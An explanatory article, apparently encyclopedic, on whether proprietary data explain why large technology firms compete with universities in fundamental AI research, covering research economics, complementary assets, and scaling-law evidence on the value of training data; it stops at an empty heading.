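# Proprietary data and the competition between technology firms and universities in fundamental AI research

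## Why firms were expected to leave basic research to universities

Fundamental research, also called basic research, aims at general understanding or methods rather than a particular product. Since the Second World War, economists have mostly treated it as work for universities and government laboratories, with companies turning the results into goods. Artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computer science that builds systems able to recognise images, translate, write and solve problems, does not fit that pattern. Google, Meta and a few other large technology firms fund and carry out much of the field's fundamental research, and they publish some of it. One explanation, which Hartmann and Henkel set out in 2020, is that these firms hold proprietary data, which they control and can keep others from using.

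Most current AI systems are models, which are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers. A computer sets these numbers by working through examples, called training data, which can be text, images, recordings or logs of what users did. Compute is the computing power researchers use to train, run or experiment on models. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict unlabelled data such as text. Shorter stages then fit the model to particular tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

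### Why a discovery is hard to sell

A discovery is non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use it without using it up. Copying it also costs almost nothing. Once it exists, society therefore gains most if everyone can have it for free, but then whoever paid for it earns nothing from it.

The economist Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that discoverers have trouble charging for the information they produce. The first buyer can copy the information and pass it on, which ends the seller's monopoly. Buyers will also want to inspect the information before paying, but once they have, they already possess it. Patents help only in part, because using information reveals some of it and employees carry it to their next job. Arrow's example is a metal found, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. A patent holder might be able to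 charge people who use the metal for its heat resistance. But an inventor who hears of the result and tests chemically related metals has also used the discovery, and Arrow thought no tolerable patent law could collect payment for that.

Basic research suffers most from this, because its results serve mainly as inputs to other people's inventions. Arrow expected those results to have commercial value for a firm only if it could keep others from using them. Such secrecy makes everyone's research less efficient, since each decision about what to try next should draw on all earlier results. Risk adds to the problem, because insuring a research project against failure weakens the incentive to succeed. A large corporation can insure itself by running many small projects, though Arrow called this an imperfect solution.

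Appropriability is economists' term for how much of the profit from a discovery goes to whoever paid for it. If a research project costs *c* and brings total benefits *B*, of which the firm captures a share *a*, society gains whenever *B* is larger than *c*, but the firm will pay only if *aB* is larger than *c*. For example, if the cost is 30, the total benefit 100 and the firm's share one fifth, the firm would lose 10 on work that leaves society 70 better off. The firm's share tends to be smaller for more basic research, so firms fund fewer of the worthwhile projects.

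Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body not governed by profit and loss, would have to pay for basic research. The government could still hire companies to do it, but Richard Nelson had already argued for universities and public laboratories in a 1959 article on the economics of basic research. Looking back on that article in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) explained that they were the better place because they were much more used to making their findings fully public.

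Market power also affects the incentive to innovate, which matters here because the firms in question are very large. Joseph Schumpeter held that scale encourages innovation by letting firms capture more of the return. *Mega Firms Are More Crucial Than Ever for Innovation* (ITIF, 2023) invokes this view against tougher antitrust enforcement. Arrow, by contrast, calculated that a monopolist's existing profits weaken its reason to invent. If an invention cuts costs drastically, a monopolist that earned profits *P* before it and *P′* after it gains only *P′* − *P*, while an outside inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry can collect all of *P′*. But Arrow assumed that the inventor could charge for every use, and granted that a monopoly might have the advantage where that assumption fails. It usually does fail for basic research, so Schumpeter's argument is stronger there than in the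 case Arrow calculated.

### Why some firms paid for it anyway

Nelson allowed for exceptions in his 1959 article. He expected diversified firms to do more basic research because it yields unplanned results, and a firm with many product lines is more likely to find a use for them. Consistent with this, Arora and Belenzon found that the American companies that invested early in scientific research were large, diversified and active in concentrated industries, so they could capture much of the return on what was otherwise a public good.

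In 1990 the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg examined why firms pay for basic research themselves. AcaWiki's summary of his article, *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, gives several answers. An established firm can plan far enough ahead to treat basic research as a very long-term investment. People working on an applied problem sometimes make a fundamental discovery by accident. Belonging to a research community may be the best way for a firm to keep up with it, and where the government is the only customer, good science can signal the firm's competence.

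Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, developed the point about keeping up into a theory. Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. It depends on what the firm already knows, and a firm builds it largely by doing its own research. In their theory, a company may fund basic research even if nearly all the results leak out, because the work leaves it with people who can quickly exploit the next advance or respond to a competitor's.

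Unlike Arrow's argument, the theory predicts that a firm might spend more on research when other firms' findings leak more freely, because there is more to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal looked for this effect in data on the research and development (R&D) spending of 1,302 lines of business. In chemicals and in electrical equipment, R&D intensity rose with leakage after they controlled for demand and technological opportunity. However, they did not regard this as a direct test of their model, the effect fell just short of statistical significance under one of their estimation methods, and the figures cover all R&D, not only basic research. The need for absorptive capacity also gives a firm a reason to employ enough scientists to follow a field closely, but hardly a reason to spend enough to lead it.

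### The rise and retreat of the corporate laboratory

American companies did not start out as centres of science. In the 1870s and 1880s the railroads and Western Union bought most of their inventions from outsiders, and the first industrial laboratories mainly tested supplies such as steel rails and lubricating oil (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018, *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem*). Between 1921 and 1946 the number of scientists and engineers in US manufacturing rose from under 3,000 to nearly 46,000. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, employed 15,000 people at its peak in the late 1960s, about 1,200 of whom had doctorates. Its researchers developed the transistor and the Unix operating system.

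Large firms then pulled back from research. Xerox had become a cautionary tale because its laboratory invented the graphical user interface, but Apple and Microsoft made the money from it. The Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 let universities own patents on publicly funded discoveries, and venture capital paid for start-ups to develop them, so companies could buy discoveries they once had to make themselves. Basic and applied research together fell from 28 percent of US corporate R&D in 1985 to less than 20 percent in 2015, with development making up the rest.

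The most detailed evidence on the retreat comes from Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, also published in 2018. They linked 4,068 listed US companies to about 450,000 scientific articles with at least one company author, for the years 1980 to 2006. Publishing fell across a broad range of industries, with biotechnology a possible exception. Part of the fall came from new firms that published little or nothing, but firms with established research programmes also cut back markedly, and the drop was steepest among high-quality papers. The study also estimated that investors and acquirers came to pay less for a firm's science, judged by its publications, but not for its patents.

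Arora and colleagues thought the fall in publications was best explained by lower private returns to research, though they could not rule out that research had become more expensive or that firms had grown more secretive. They found no sign that inventions had come to rely less on science, or on older science. Firms therefore still needed science but had less reason to produce it themselves. Nelson and Arrow would have expected this division of labour to appear decades earlier.

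### How far corporate science has come back

Those data end in 2006, before the present wave of AI. Patents suggest a recovery since then among the very largest companies. *Mega Firms and Recent Trends in the U.S. Innovation* tracks novel patents, which combine technological components for the first time. The largest firms' contribution to these patents shrank until about 2000, then rebounded strongly as a new set of companies grew to that size. A later version of the work, *Mega Firms and New Technology*, links the rise to growing cash reserves and a widening range of technologies, much as Nelson's point about diversified firms would suggest. But a novel patent is not basic research, and corporate patents and corporate papers moved in opposite directions between 1980 and 2006, so the rebound in patents is little evidence of a rebound in basic research.

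In *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* (2025), Arora, Belenzon and colleagues report that patents now cite novel science less than they used to, and that this decline has accompanied the withdrawal of large firms, above all from the physical sciences. Start-ups have filled the gap in the life sciences and information technology, but not in chemicals or materials. *The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America* (2025), by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, argues that most of the laboratories of 1945 to 1980 existed to absorb outside science, and lost their purpose once universities and start-ups began to commercialise it themselves. Only a small group of leading firms still invests in basic science. In the post-war decades, the leaders were the firms closest to the technological frontier, with more market power and more government contracts than the rest. Size alone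 does not put a company in today's group, at least by publication counts. Briefly's news digest *What incentives do companies need to publish research?* credits Amazon with just over 200 indexed papers in 2024, compared with some 30,000 a year for all US firms.

Corporate science has revived in only a few fields. One is quantum computing, where US corporations lead in both the science and the technology, according to Duke CE. AI is the larger case, and some of the closest observers did not expect it. In *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2019) described three decades in which universities had come to specialise in research and large corporations in development. In their conclusion, which Caixin (2019) printed in Chinese, they doubted that the mass hiring of data scientists and machine-learning experts heralded a return of corporate research. They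 expected quick gains from applications such as better auctions and advertising, after which the old difficulty of running long-term research inside a profit-seeking firm would return. Their forecast has held up fairly well for industry as a whole, but not for AI.

Part of the reason is the kind of science AI is. Nelson came to think that his 1959 article had drawn too sharp a line between basic research and practical aims. Much basic research seeks deep understanding with a practical problem in mind, and Nelson named computer science as one field where this is normal. In such a field, a general result may need little further work to become a product, so the firm that pays for the research can expect to capture more of the benefit.

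Access to data and computing power also matters. In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) traces the history of distillation, a technique for training a small model to reproduce the behaviour of a large one. Researchers at Cornell developed the idea in 2006. Nearly a decade later Geoffrey Hinton, who had moved from the University of Toronto to Google, and his colleagues extended it to neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI, and showed that it worked at scale. They used Google's private speech and image data and its computing infrastructure. The result was clearly useful to Google because a smaller model can run on a phone. The team's paper was rejected by the conference they submitted it to and never formally published, but by May 2023 it had more than 14,000 citations.

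### Three meanings of "out-compete"

The distillation paper would add little or nothing to a count of formal publications, yet it is among the most influential papers in its field. Whether companies outcompete universities in AI research depends on which of three measures one uses, two of which are formal publications and influence.

The number of papers is the simplest measure of an organisation's research. It leaves out any results the organisation keeps secret, and it gives a trivial paper the same weight as a seminal one.

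Influence, usually measured by citations, can differ widely from the number of papers published. Yue found that at leading AI conferences, papers with a company involved received an average of 115 citations, compared with 38 for papers without one. Most of that gap reflects who does the work, because companies attract strong researchers. To account for this, Yue followed 3,965 researchers who worked for a university and a company at the same time, and compared the papers each wrote with the university to those each wrote with the company. After adjustment for field, papers with company involvement still received 12 to 44 percent more citations, a far smaller advantage than the raw averages imply.

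A company can build a better system without doing any new fundamental research. It can top a benchmark without publishing anything, for instance by applying a university's method to more data and compute than the university has. Its lead is then in engineering and resources. Private data might also help a great deal with this kind of lead but barely at all with a lead in fundamental research. Millions of recordings of customers' voices could give a firm the best speech recogniser in the world without leading to any new ideas about how machines learn.

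## The argument that owning data gives firms an advantage

Hartmann and Henkel (2020), in *The rise of corporate science in AI*, argued that companies do fundamental AI research mainly because data play a central role in their business models. Large technology firms create and own big data sets, which gives them an advantage over universities in AI research. Owning the data may also make it easier for a firm to publish, because it can still profit from a method after making it public.

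According to Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, Hartmann and Henkel used data on 15,000 articles from five AI conferences from 2004 to 2016. They sorted institutions by hand into companies and others, then compared the papers. Company papers were on average about as good as academic ones, and their quality did not fall as their number grew.

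Those findings count against the idea that companies were filling conference programmes with weak papers for publicity. They are much weaker evidence about the role of data, because a company that hired good professors and left them alone would also publish more papers of the same quality. Färber and Tampakis list the hiring of academics and the greater computing power of large firms as rival explanations for the strength of company research.

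The timing of Hartmann and Henkel's data also fits the argument poorly. Private data should matter most for deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers and needs large amounts of data. But most of the publications they studied date from before 2012, when deep learning was only beginning to take over the field. Färber and Tampakis, who found that company papers were cited far more in later years, think the earlier finding of rough equality may well be right for its period.

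Hartmann and Henkel's other work makes a weaker claim for data. Their research group, the Dr. Theo Schöller-Chair in Munich, acknowledged in an undated project note, *Resources for Data Innovation*, that only anecdotal evidence supported the common view of data as the key component in machine learning. The group planned to interview the heads of machine-learning companies. Hartmann also wrote a dissertation on the subject, combining case studies with a survey. According to the publisher's summary of Hartmann's *Profiting from Artificial Intelligence*, data "partially" explain the growth of company AI research, and whether they give a firm a competitive advantage depends on what it sells.

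### From customer records to research results

The argument starts with data that companies collect in the course of business. A search engine has to record queries and clicks to bill advertisers and fix faults, whether or not the company does any research. Baden Fuller and Haefliger (2020), in *Generating and Leveraging Customer Data Assets*, point out that customers create such data themselves, which business scholars had almost totally overlooked because they were studying assets that other firms supply. The amount of data also tends to grow. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a loop in which more users generate more data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. A university has no customers of this kind, so to get similar records it would have to launch a popular service or pay people to produce them.

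The company must also be able to keep others from using its data. Data are non-rival, like the discoveries Arrow wrote about, but they are easier to keep secret, because a search engine can answer a billion queries without showing anyone its logs. *AI and the Economy* notes that competitors often cannot buy valuable data sets or easily reproduce them. By contrast, anyone with enough money can rent computing power. But a company's control over its data is worth little if other data that would teach a model much the same things are freely available.

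Owning data gives firms an advantage only if the data also make research more productive. Jee and Sohn's *Firms' influence on the evolution of published knowledge when a science-related technology emerges* (2022) describes big data and computing power as the assets that AI research requires, and firms as holding most of both. Data can allow otherwise impossible experiments and draw attention to problems that outsiders never see, such as the kinds of sentence that a translation service keeps getting wrong. Yue lists data sets among the things companies offer researchers, along with funding, collaborators, engineers and technical problems. A researcher who joins a company gets all of these at once, so it is hard to tell how much the data contribute.

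Finally, the argument requires that better methods make the data more valuable. A company with a billion photographs can do little with them until someone invents a way for a computer to recognise what they show. Jee and Sohn (2023), in *A firm's creation of proprietary knowledge linked to the knowledge spilled over*, regard the need for big data, both to do the research and to profit from it, as an important feature of the firms that publish on AI.

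But a method that learned as much from a thousand photographs as older ones did from a billion would make a huge collection less valuable. A firm that depended on its collection for its lead over competitors would have little reason to pay for such a method, and even less to publish it. So owning data gives firms a motive to study methods that use a lot of it, but not necessarily to do fundamental research in general.

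The argument holds only if data helps a firm both do research and profit from it. If data only raised the profit, a firm could wait for universities to invent new methods and then apply them to its own records for free. If data only made the research easier, the firm would make more discoveries but lose much of the profit to imitators, as Arrow feared.

### Why a firm could publish a method and still profit

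The idea that a firm can profit from something it cannot protect comes from the economist Teece (1986), in *Profiting From Technological Innovation*. Innovators often earn little from their innovations while imitators and customers do well. Teece argued that this happens because, when imitation is easy, the profits may go to whoever owns certain complementary assets, which are things a firm needs besides the invention to make money from it, such as a factory or a distribution network.

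Teece's main example, in a revised version called *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, is the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British firm EMI, invented it, and EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973. EMI lost its market lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. The scanner was far more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide. General Electric and Technicare could provide them, and were able to copy the scanner's essential features once it was on sale. In 1979, Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize, and the collapse of the scanner business pushed EMI into a takeover.

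Teece called a complementary asset generic if it does not have to be tailored to the invention, like most of the equipment in a running-shoe factory. Anyone can get such equipment, so owning it gives a firm no special advantage. An asset is specialised if only one of the two, the asset or the invention, depends on the other. It is cospecialised if each depends on the other, as Mazda's rotary engine and the workshops able to repair it did. If the invention is easy to copy and a single firm has a complete monopoly over a specialised asset, all of the profit could conceivably go to that firm, though Teece thought such cases were rare.

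In Teece's terms, an AI method is the invention and the data are the complementary asset. His example of a technology that is almost impossible to protect is an algorithm, the simplex method for solving planning problems. A search company that publishes a better way to rank web pages therefore gives away something it might not have kept to itself for long, but it keeps the click records that make the method work well. The two are close to cospecialised, since the method needs records to learn from and the records are of little use without a method.

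Owning data would ease a conflict that holds back corporate science more generally, which is that a firm's published research can also help its rivals. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) examines 800,000 publications by listed American firms from 1980 to 2015, along with the patents that cited them. Firms did more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when rivals used it. Citations from rivals' patents also grew faster than citations from the firms' own patents. If rivals can read a paper but lack the data to exploit it, the firm has less to fear from publishing.

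Firms also need a reason to publish, and Jee and Sohn collect several from earlier research. Publishing can attract top scientists and prevent anyone else from patenting the idea, and outside researchers may improve the method at no cost to the firm. Their own study examined AI papers that firms published from 2006 to 2017 and the later papers that cited them. More patents followed when there were more of these later papers, and when they stayed closer to the original idea. Outsiders obtained some of the patents, but the link was significantly stronger for the firm that had published the original paper. Private data could explain this, but so could the firm's engineering skill or its better knowledge of the idea.

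Besides data, another complementary asset in AI is the ability to adapt a general method to a particular product, which Jee and Sohn consider crucial. They note that IBM publishes a great deal of AI research but also holds many AI patents and keeps the key knowledge behind its Watson platform secret. IBM evidently did not think its other assets protected it enough to publish everything.

Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, argued that no innovator can in practice own all the complementary assets required by an enabling technology, which is one with uses in many industries. For example, a search company that publishes a general method for learning from images has no medical scans or satellite photographs of its own, so much of the benefit will go to others. The more fundamental the research, the more of its uses will require data the firm does not own. This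 is Arrow's problem again, and it further limits how much basic research the argument can explain.

The CAT scanner is also a problem for the argument. General Electric had the complementary assets and did well out of the scanner, but EMI invented it. Teece's theory explains who profits from an invention once it exists, so a firm with valuable data might conclude that it should leave the research to universities. It has a reason to do the research itself only if universities would not produce the methods it needs, or would take too long. Universities could fall short because they lack the data, but also because they lack the computing power or are interested in other problems.

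### Large businesses and large data sets

A firm could gain from paying for research that it then gives away. Suppose a new method costs 200 million dollars to develop and raises the value of any business that uses it by 1 percent. It would add 1 billion dollars to a business worth 100 billion, but only 10 million to one worth 1 billion. Only the larger business would pay for the research, and it would still make a net gain of 800 million dollars if it published the method and the smaller one used it too.

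In general, if a business is worth *R*, the method raises its value by a fraction *v*, and the research costs *c*, the owner will pay for the research when *vR* is larger than *c*. With the figures above, the owner of any business worth more than 20 billion dollars will pay. The larger business receives 99 percent of the two businesses' combined gain, even though it keeps nothing secret. Arrow's problem hardly arises, because one firm already owns almost all of the activity that benefits from the method.

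However, the example does not involve data. An oil company worth 100 billion dollars would have as much reason to pay for a method that raised its value by 1 percent. This is the older argument that large firms capture more of the return on research, and it may explain much of what Hartmann and Henkel attributed to data.

Data affect how much a method is worth to a firm only if they change the percentage by which the method increases the value of the firm's business. Suppose two businesses are each worth 100 billion dollars, and a method adds 1 percent to the value of the one that has the records it needs but only 0.1 percent to the value of the one that lacks them. The method is worth 1 billion dollars to the first and 100 million to the second, so only the first would pay 200 million for it. Finding out whether size or data explains a firm's research would require comparing firms of similar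 size with different data. Such comparisons are difficult because companies with many users tend to have both a large business and a lot of data.

The calculation also assumes that nobody else would develop the method. If a university would publish an equally good one at the same time with probability *q*, the large business gains only (1 − *q*) × 1 billion dollars on average by paying to develop it, so it should pay only if *q* is below 80 percent. Competition could shrink the gain further. If a rival with similar data adopts the method, both products improve and neither firm wins customers from the other, so users may get most of the benefit.

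### Absolute and comparative advantage

Färber and Tampakis describe Hartmann and Henkel's claim as being about comparative advantage, which is easy to confuse with absolute advantage. A firm has a comparative advantage over a university in some kind of research if it gives up less other research than the university does to get the same results. It has an absolute advantage if it gets more results from the same effort.

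Suppose, again for illustration, that researchers can work on data-heavy problems, which need large data sets, or on data-light problems, such as proving why a method works. The table shows how many results one team could produce in a year if it did only one kind of work.

| | Data-heavy results | Data-light results | Data-heavy results given up for each data-light result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 10 | 5 | 2 |
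| University | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

The firm has an absolute advantage in both kinds of research. But it gives up two data-heavy results for each data-light one it produces, while the university gives up only half a data-heavy result. The university therefore has a comparative advantage in data-light work and should do that work.

If each team divided its year equally between the two kinds of work, together they would produce 6 data-heavy and 4.5 data-light results. If instead the university team did only data-light work and the firm's team spent nine tenths of its time on data-heavy problems, they would produce 9 data-heavy results and the same 4.5 data-light ones, a gain of three results without any extra people or money.

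Good researchers alone would not create this pattern. If the firm hired people who were twice as productive at everything, its figures would rise to 20 and 10, and it would still give up two data-heavy results for each data-light one. Private data raise only the data-heavy figure. Suppose that access to the firm's data makes any team four times as productive at data-heavy work. Without the data, the firm would produce 2.5 data-heavy or 5 data-light results, 25 percent more than the university in both cases, and would have no reason to specialise. If the university had the data too, it could produce 8 data-heavy results, and the firm would again be ahead by 25 percent in both kinds of work.

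The effect of computing power is harder to separate from that of data, because both help most with data-heavy problems. The example also treats all results as equally valuable, whereas a firm will choose the most profitable work. Comparative advantage shows which division of labour would produce the most research, but firms and universities may not divide the work that way.

Counts of papers and citations can show at most that companies are ahead of universities, which could be because of talent, money or computing power rather than data. Evidence for a comparative advantage would be that companies and universities work on different kinds of problems, or that companies lead by more on some kinds than on others.

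### Five predictions

If exclusive data are the main reason for the strength of company research, the following should be true.

1. Companies lead universities by most in fields where the important data are exclusive, and by least where everyone works with the same public data. If computing power were the main reason, companies would lead wherever experiments are expensive, even with public data.

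2. The papers that account for the companies' lead use private data. If the authors trained and tested their models on data that anyone could download, private data probably did little to make the research more productive. The firm's data might still explain why it was willing to pay for the work.

3. Companies publish their methods and keep their data. This is a weak test if it comes out as expected, because privacy law and ordinary commercial caution would also lead a company to keep customer records to itself. It would be more telling if companies began to hide their methods as well, since that would suggest they did not trust their data to protect their profits.

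4. Companies stay ahead when they and universities have equally good researchers and the same amount of computing power. Such a comparison would have to allow for the size of the business too, since a large firm can afford more research of every kind.

5. The lead narrows when outsiders gain access to the data. If a company releases a large data set and universities still do not catch up in that field, something else was holding them back. But companies decide what to release and may choose data they no longer need, so the most informative cases are those in which a court, a regulator or a leak made the choice for them.

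## How much research gains from more data

Exclusive data can explain why companies do well in AI research only if extra data help researchers a good deal. Most measurements cover only how much a model improves when it trains on more examples. The model improves steadily but by less and less as data are added, and the gains depend on having a large enough model and enough compute to use the data.

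### Google's 300 million images

In 2017 most computer-vision researchers still trained their models on ImageNet, a public set of about a million labelled photographs, although models and chips had improved greatly since its release. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) trained models on JFT-300M, a private set about 250 times larger. It held 300 million images and grew out of the data behind Google's image search. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) describes it as an internal data set that Google uses for both research and applications. Hinton's team had introduced an earlier version in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015).

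Software labelled the images using web pages, the links between them and feedback from users. About a fifth of the 375 million labels were wrong. For instance, a pair of tortoise-shell glasses might be labelled "tortoise".

The team trained a standard neural network on JFT-300M, adapted it to several benchmarks and compared it with the same network trained on ImageNet. On COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs, the network scored 34.3 when trained on ImageNet, 36.7 when trained on JFT-300M and 37.4 when trained on both. The JFT-300M network also raised the score on PASCAL VOC, an older detection test, from 76.3 to 81.4, and accuracy at classifying ImageNet's own photographs from 77.5 to 79.2 percent. These scores were at or near the record at the time, but the gains were modest for 250 times as many images.

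Sun and colleagues also trained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of points, and the gains had not levelled off at 300 million. The number of categories made little difference. With 30 million images, a network trained on all 18,291 categories scored 31.9 on COCO, and one trained on only the categories that matched ImageNet's scored 31.2.

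The larger network gained more from the extra data, which added about 3 points for a network with 152 layers but less than 2 for one with 50. Compute was a limit even for Google. Four passes through the images took two months on 50 graphics processors, and the full schedule called for about ten passes. The researchers thought their results understated the value of the data, because they had chosen the training settings from experience with a million images.

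An earlier group trained on 100 million public Flickr photographs and saw detection scores level off. Sun and colleagues suggested that the group's networks were too small, but also that JFT-300M was more varied and had cleaner labels because of user feedback. The explanation based on variety and labels would favour proprietary data, but they did not test it by training the same network on both collections.

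### How error falls as data grow

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as data, model size or compute grow. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu looked for such laws in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained models on larger and larger portions of each data set, using about 50 years of processor time in all.

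In each field the error followed a power law, in proportion to *m*⁻ᵏ, where *m* is the number of training examples. Theory had suggested that *k* should be 0.5 or 1. Halving the error would take four times as much data if *k* were 0.5, and twice as much if it were 1. The measured values lay between 0.07 and 0.35. At 0.35, halving the error takes about 7 times as much data, and at 0.07 it takes about 20,000 times as much. Translation, at 0.128, would need about 225 times as much.

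The law holds only over a middle range of dataset sizes. With very little data, a model does barely better than guessing, and with enough data, its error approaches a minimum that further training cannot reduce.

Better model designs lowered the error at every data size, but did not make it fall faster as data grew. A better design therefore has the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed amount. On the translation curve, a design that cuts the error by a tenth helps as much as having 2.3 times the data, whether the data set is small or large. A researcher with a modest data set can also often find out which of two designs is better, provided there is enough data for the models to do better than guessing.

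### A worked case for text

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Researchers score a model by its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

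Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with this formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added because the model is finite, and the third is the loss added because the data is finite. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *a* = 0.34, *B* = 410.7 and *b* = 0.28.

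Suppose a firm increases its training data from one trillion tokens to ten trillion. The data term is 410.7 divided by the number of tokens to the power 0.28, so it falls from about 0.18 to 0.09. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this lowers the total loss from 1.95 to 1.87, and the probability the model assigns to the right token typically rises by about 9 percent.

These constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the coloured points in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original paper had rounded *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to bias the predictions, and its fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit. The new constants are *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *a* = 0.348, *B* = 2,085 and *b* = 0.366. The table shows the data term under both sets of constants.

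| Training tokens | Data term, 2022 constants | Data term, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 100 billion | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 1 trillion | 0.18 | 0.085 |
| 10 trillion | 0.09 | 0.037 |

With the new constants, going from one to ten trillion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.05, little more than half the earlier figure. The old and new constants predict nearly the same total loss for the 70-billion-parameter model at one trillion tokens, 1.95 and 1.98 respectively. But the new constants attribute more of that loss to the unpredictability of text, which extra data cannot remove.

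Neither figure for ten trillion tokens is precise. The standard error on the new *B* is 1,293, more than half its value, and no model in the original experiments was trained on more than 500 billion tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions become less accurate the further they extend beyond the compute range used to fit it.

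Returns to data diminish under either set of constants. With the new constants, going from 10 to 100 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.26, over five times as much as going from 1 to 10 trillion. A firm with ten times as much data as its rivals therefore has a much bigger advantage in a field where data are scarce than where everyone already has trillions of tokens.

### Why data need compute

A training run takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so training the same model on ten times as many tokens takes ten times as much compute. If the compute is fixed, the model has to shrink. Suppose an organisation has just enough compute to train a 70-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens, and then obtains nine trillion more. To use them all, it would have to cut the model to 7 billion parameters. With the 2024 constants, the data term would fall from 0.085 to 0.037, but the model term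 would rise from 0.08 to 0.18. The total loss would rise from 1.98 to 2.04, so using all the extra data would give a worse result than using none of it.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Earlier work had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On a wide range of tasks, it outperformed Gopher, an earlier model that used the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens.

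A leading laboratory trained Gopher on too little data because developers were following a bad rule about how much to use, and they corrected this by using more of the text they could already get. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined the replacement, the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, and found it sound. Developers often train small models on far more than that because a smaller model is cheaper to run once people start using it, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Large collections of text are therefore more useful than the rule alone suggests.

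### Using the same data more than once

An organisation short of data can train a model on the same data several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training for up to about four epochs, or full passes through the data, was nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh text.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated data more closely, using small models and public text. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs when there were up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs when there were 300. At that point, training on the repeated data was equivalent to training once on 2.5 to 5.5 times as much fresh data. A laboratory with a third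 of its rival's data could therefore make up most of the difference by repetition, but one with a hundredth could not.

Repeating data can also make a model worse. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that the damage grows faster than the number of repeats, and about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check did worse than a single pass over the same text. With the same amount of data, repetition starts to harm larger models after fewer epochs. With a billion distinct tokens, the best number of epochs was about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters and 4 for one with 2 billion.

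A fixed collection of text therefore also limits how much compute is worth buying. With half a billion distinct tokens, the best model under Chai and Xiong's formula has 164 million parameters and trains for about five epochs, after which more compute makes the result worse. This is the best argument in these experiments for the value of data, because an organisation with plenty of compute will eventually run short of text. However, Chai and Xiong used a single training recipe. Other researchers have got more out of a fixed collection by combining several models or altering the examples, and a laboratory with little data has good reason to look for such methods.

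The advice is different for fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that repeating a small set of examples works better than adding new ones when fine-tuning on long, worked-out reasoning.

### What filtering adds

The formulas above treat all tokens as equal, although a model learns less from a page of spam than from a page of a textbook. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated how much improvements in data selection have helped. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models using combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

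Switching from the 2019 collection to the 2025 one improved models as much as using 12 times the compute would have, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute. Size can hardly explain the gain from newer collections, because even the 2019 collection had about 9 billion tokens, and the largest models in the experiment would have needed only about 6 billion at 20 tokens per parameter. Most of the improvement must have come from better text, which developers got by extracting it more cleanly from web pages and by training classifiers to pick out useful documents.

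Patel and Han warn that filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb poor text along with good. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to repeat it more often. They add that better model designs may have been valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment with small models cannot detect. Still, all the text they used was public. The twelvefold gain is evidence that data matter a great deal, but it came from knowing how to select text and required no exclusive access.

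### OpenAI's loss record

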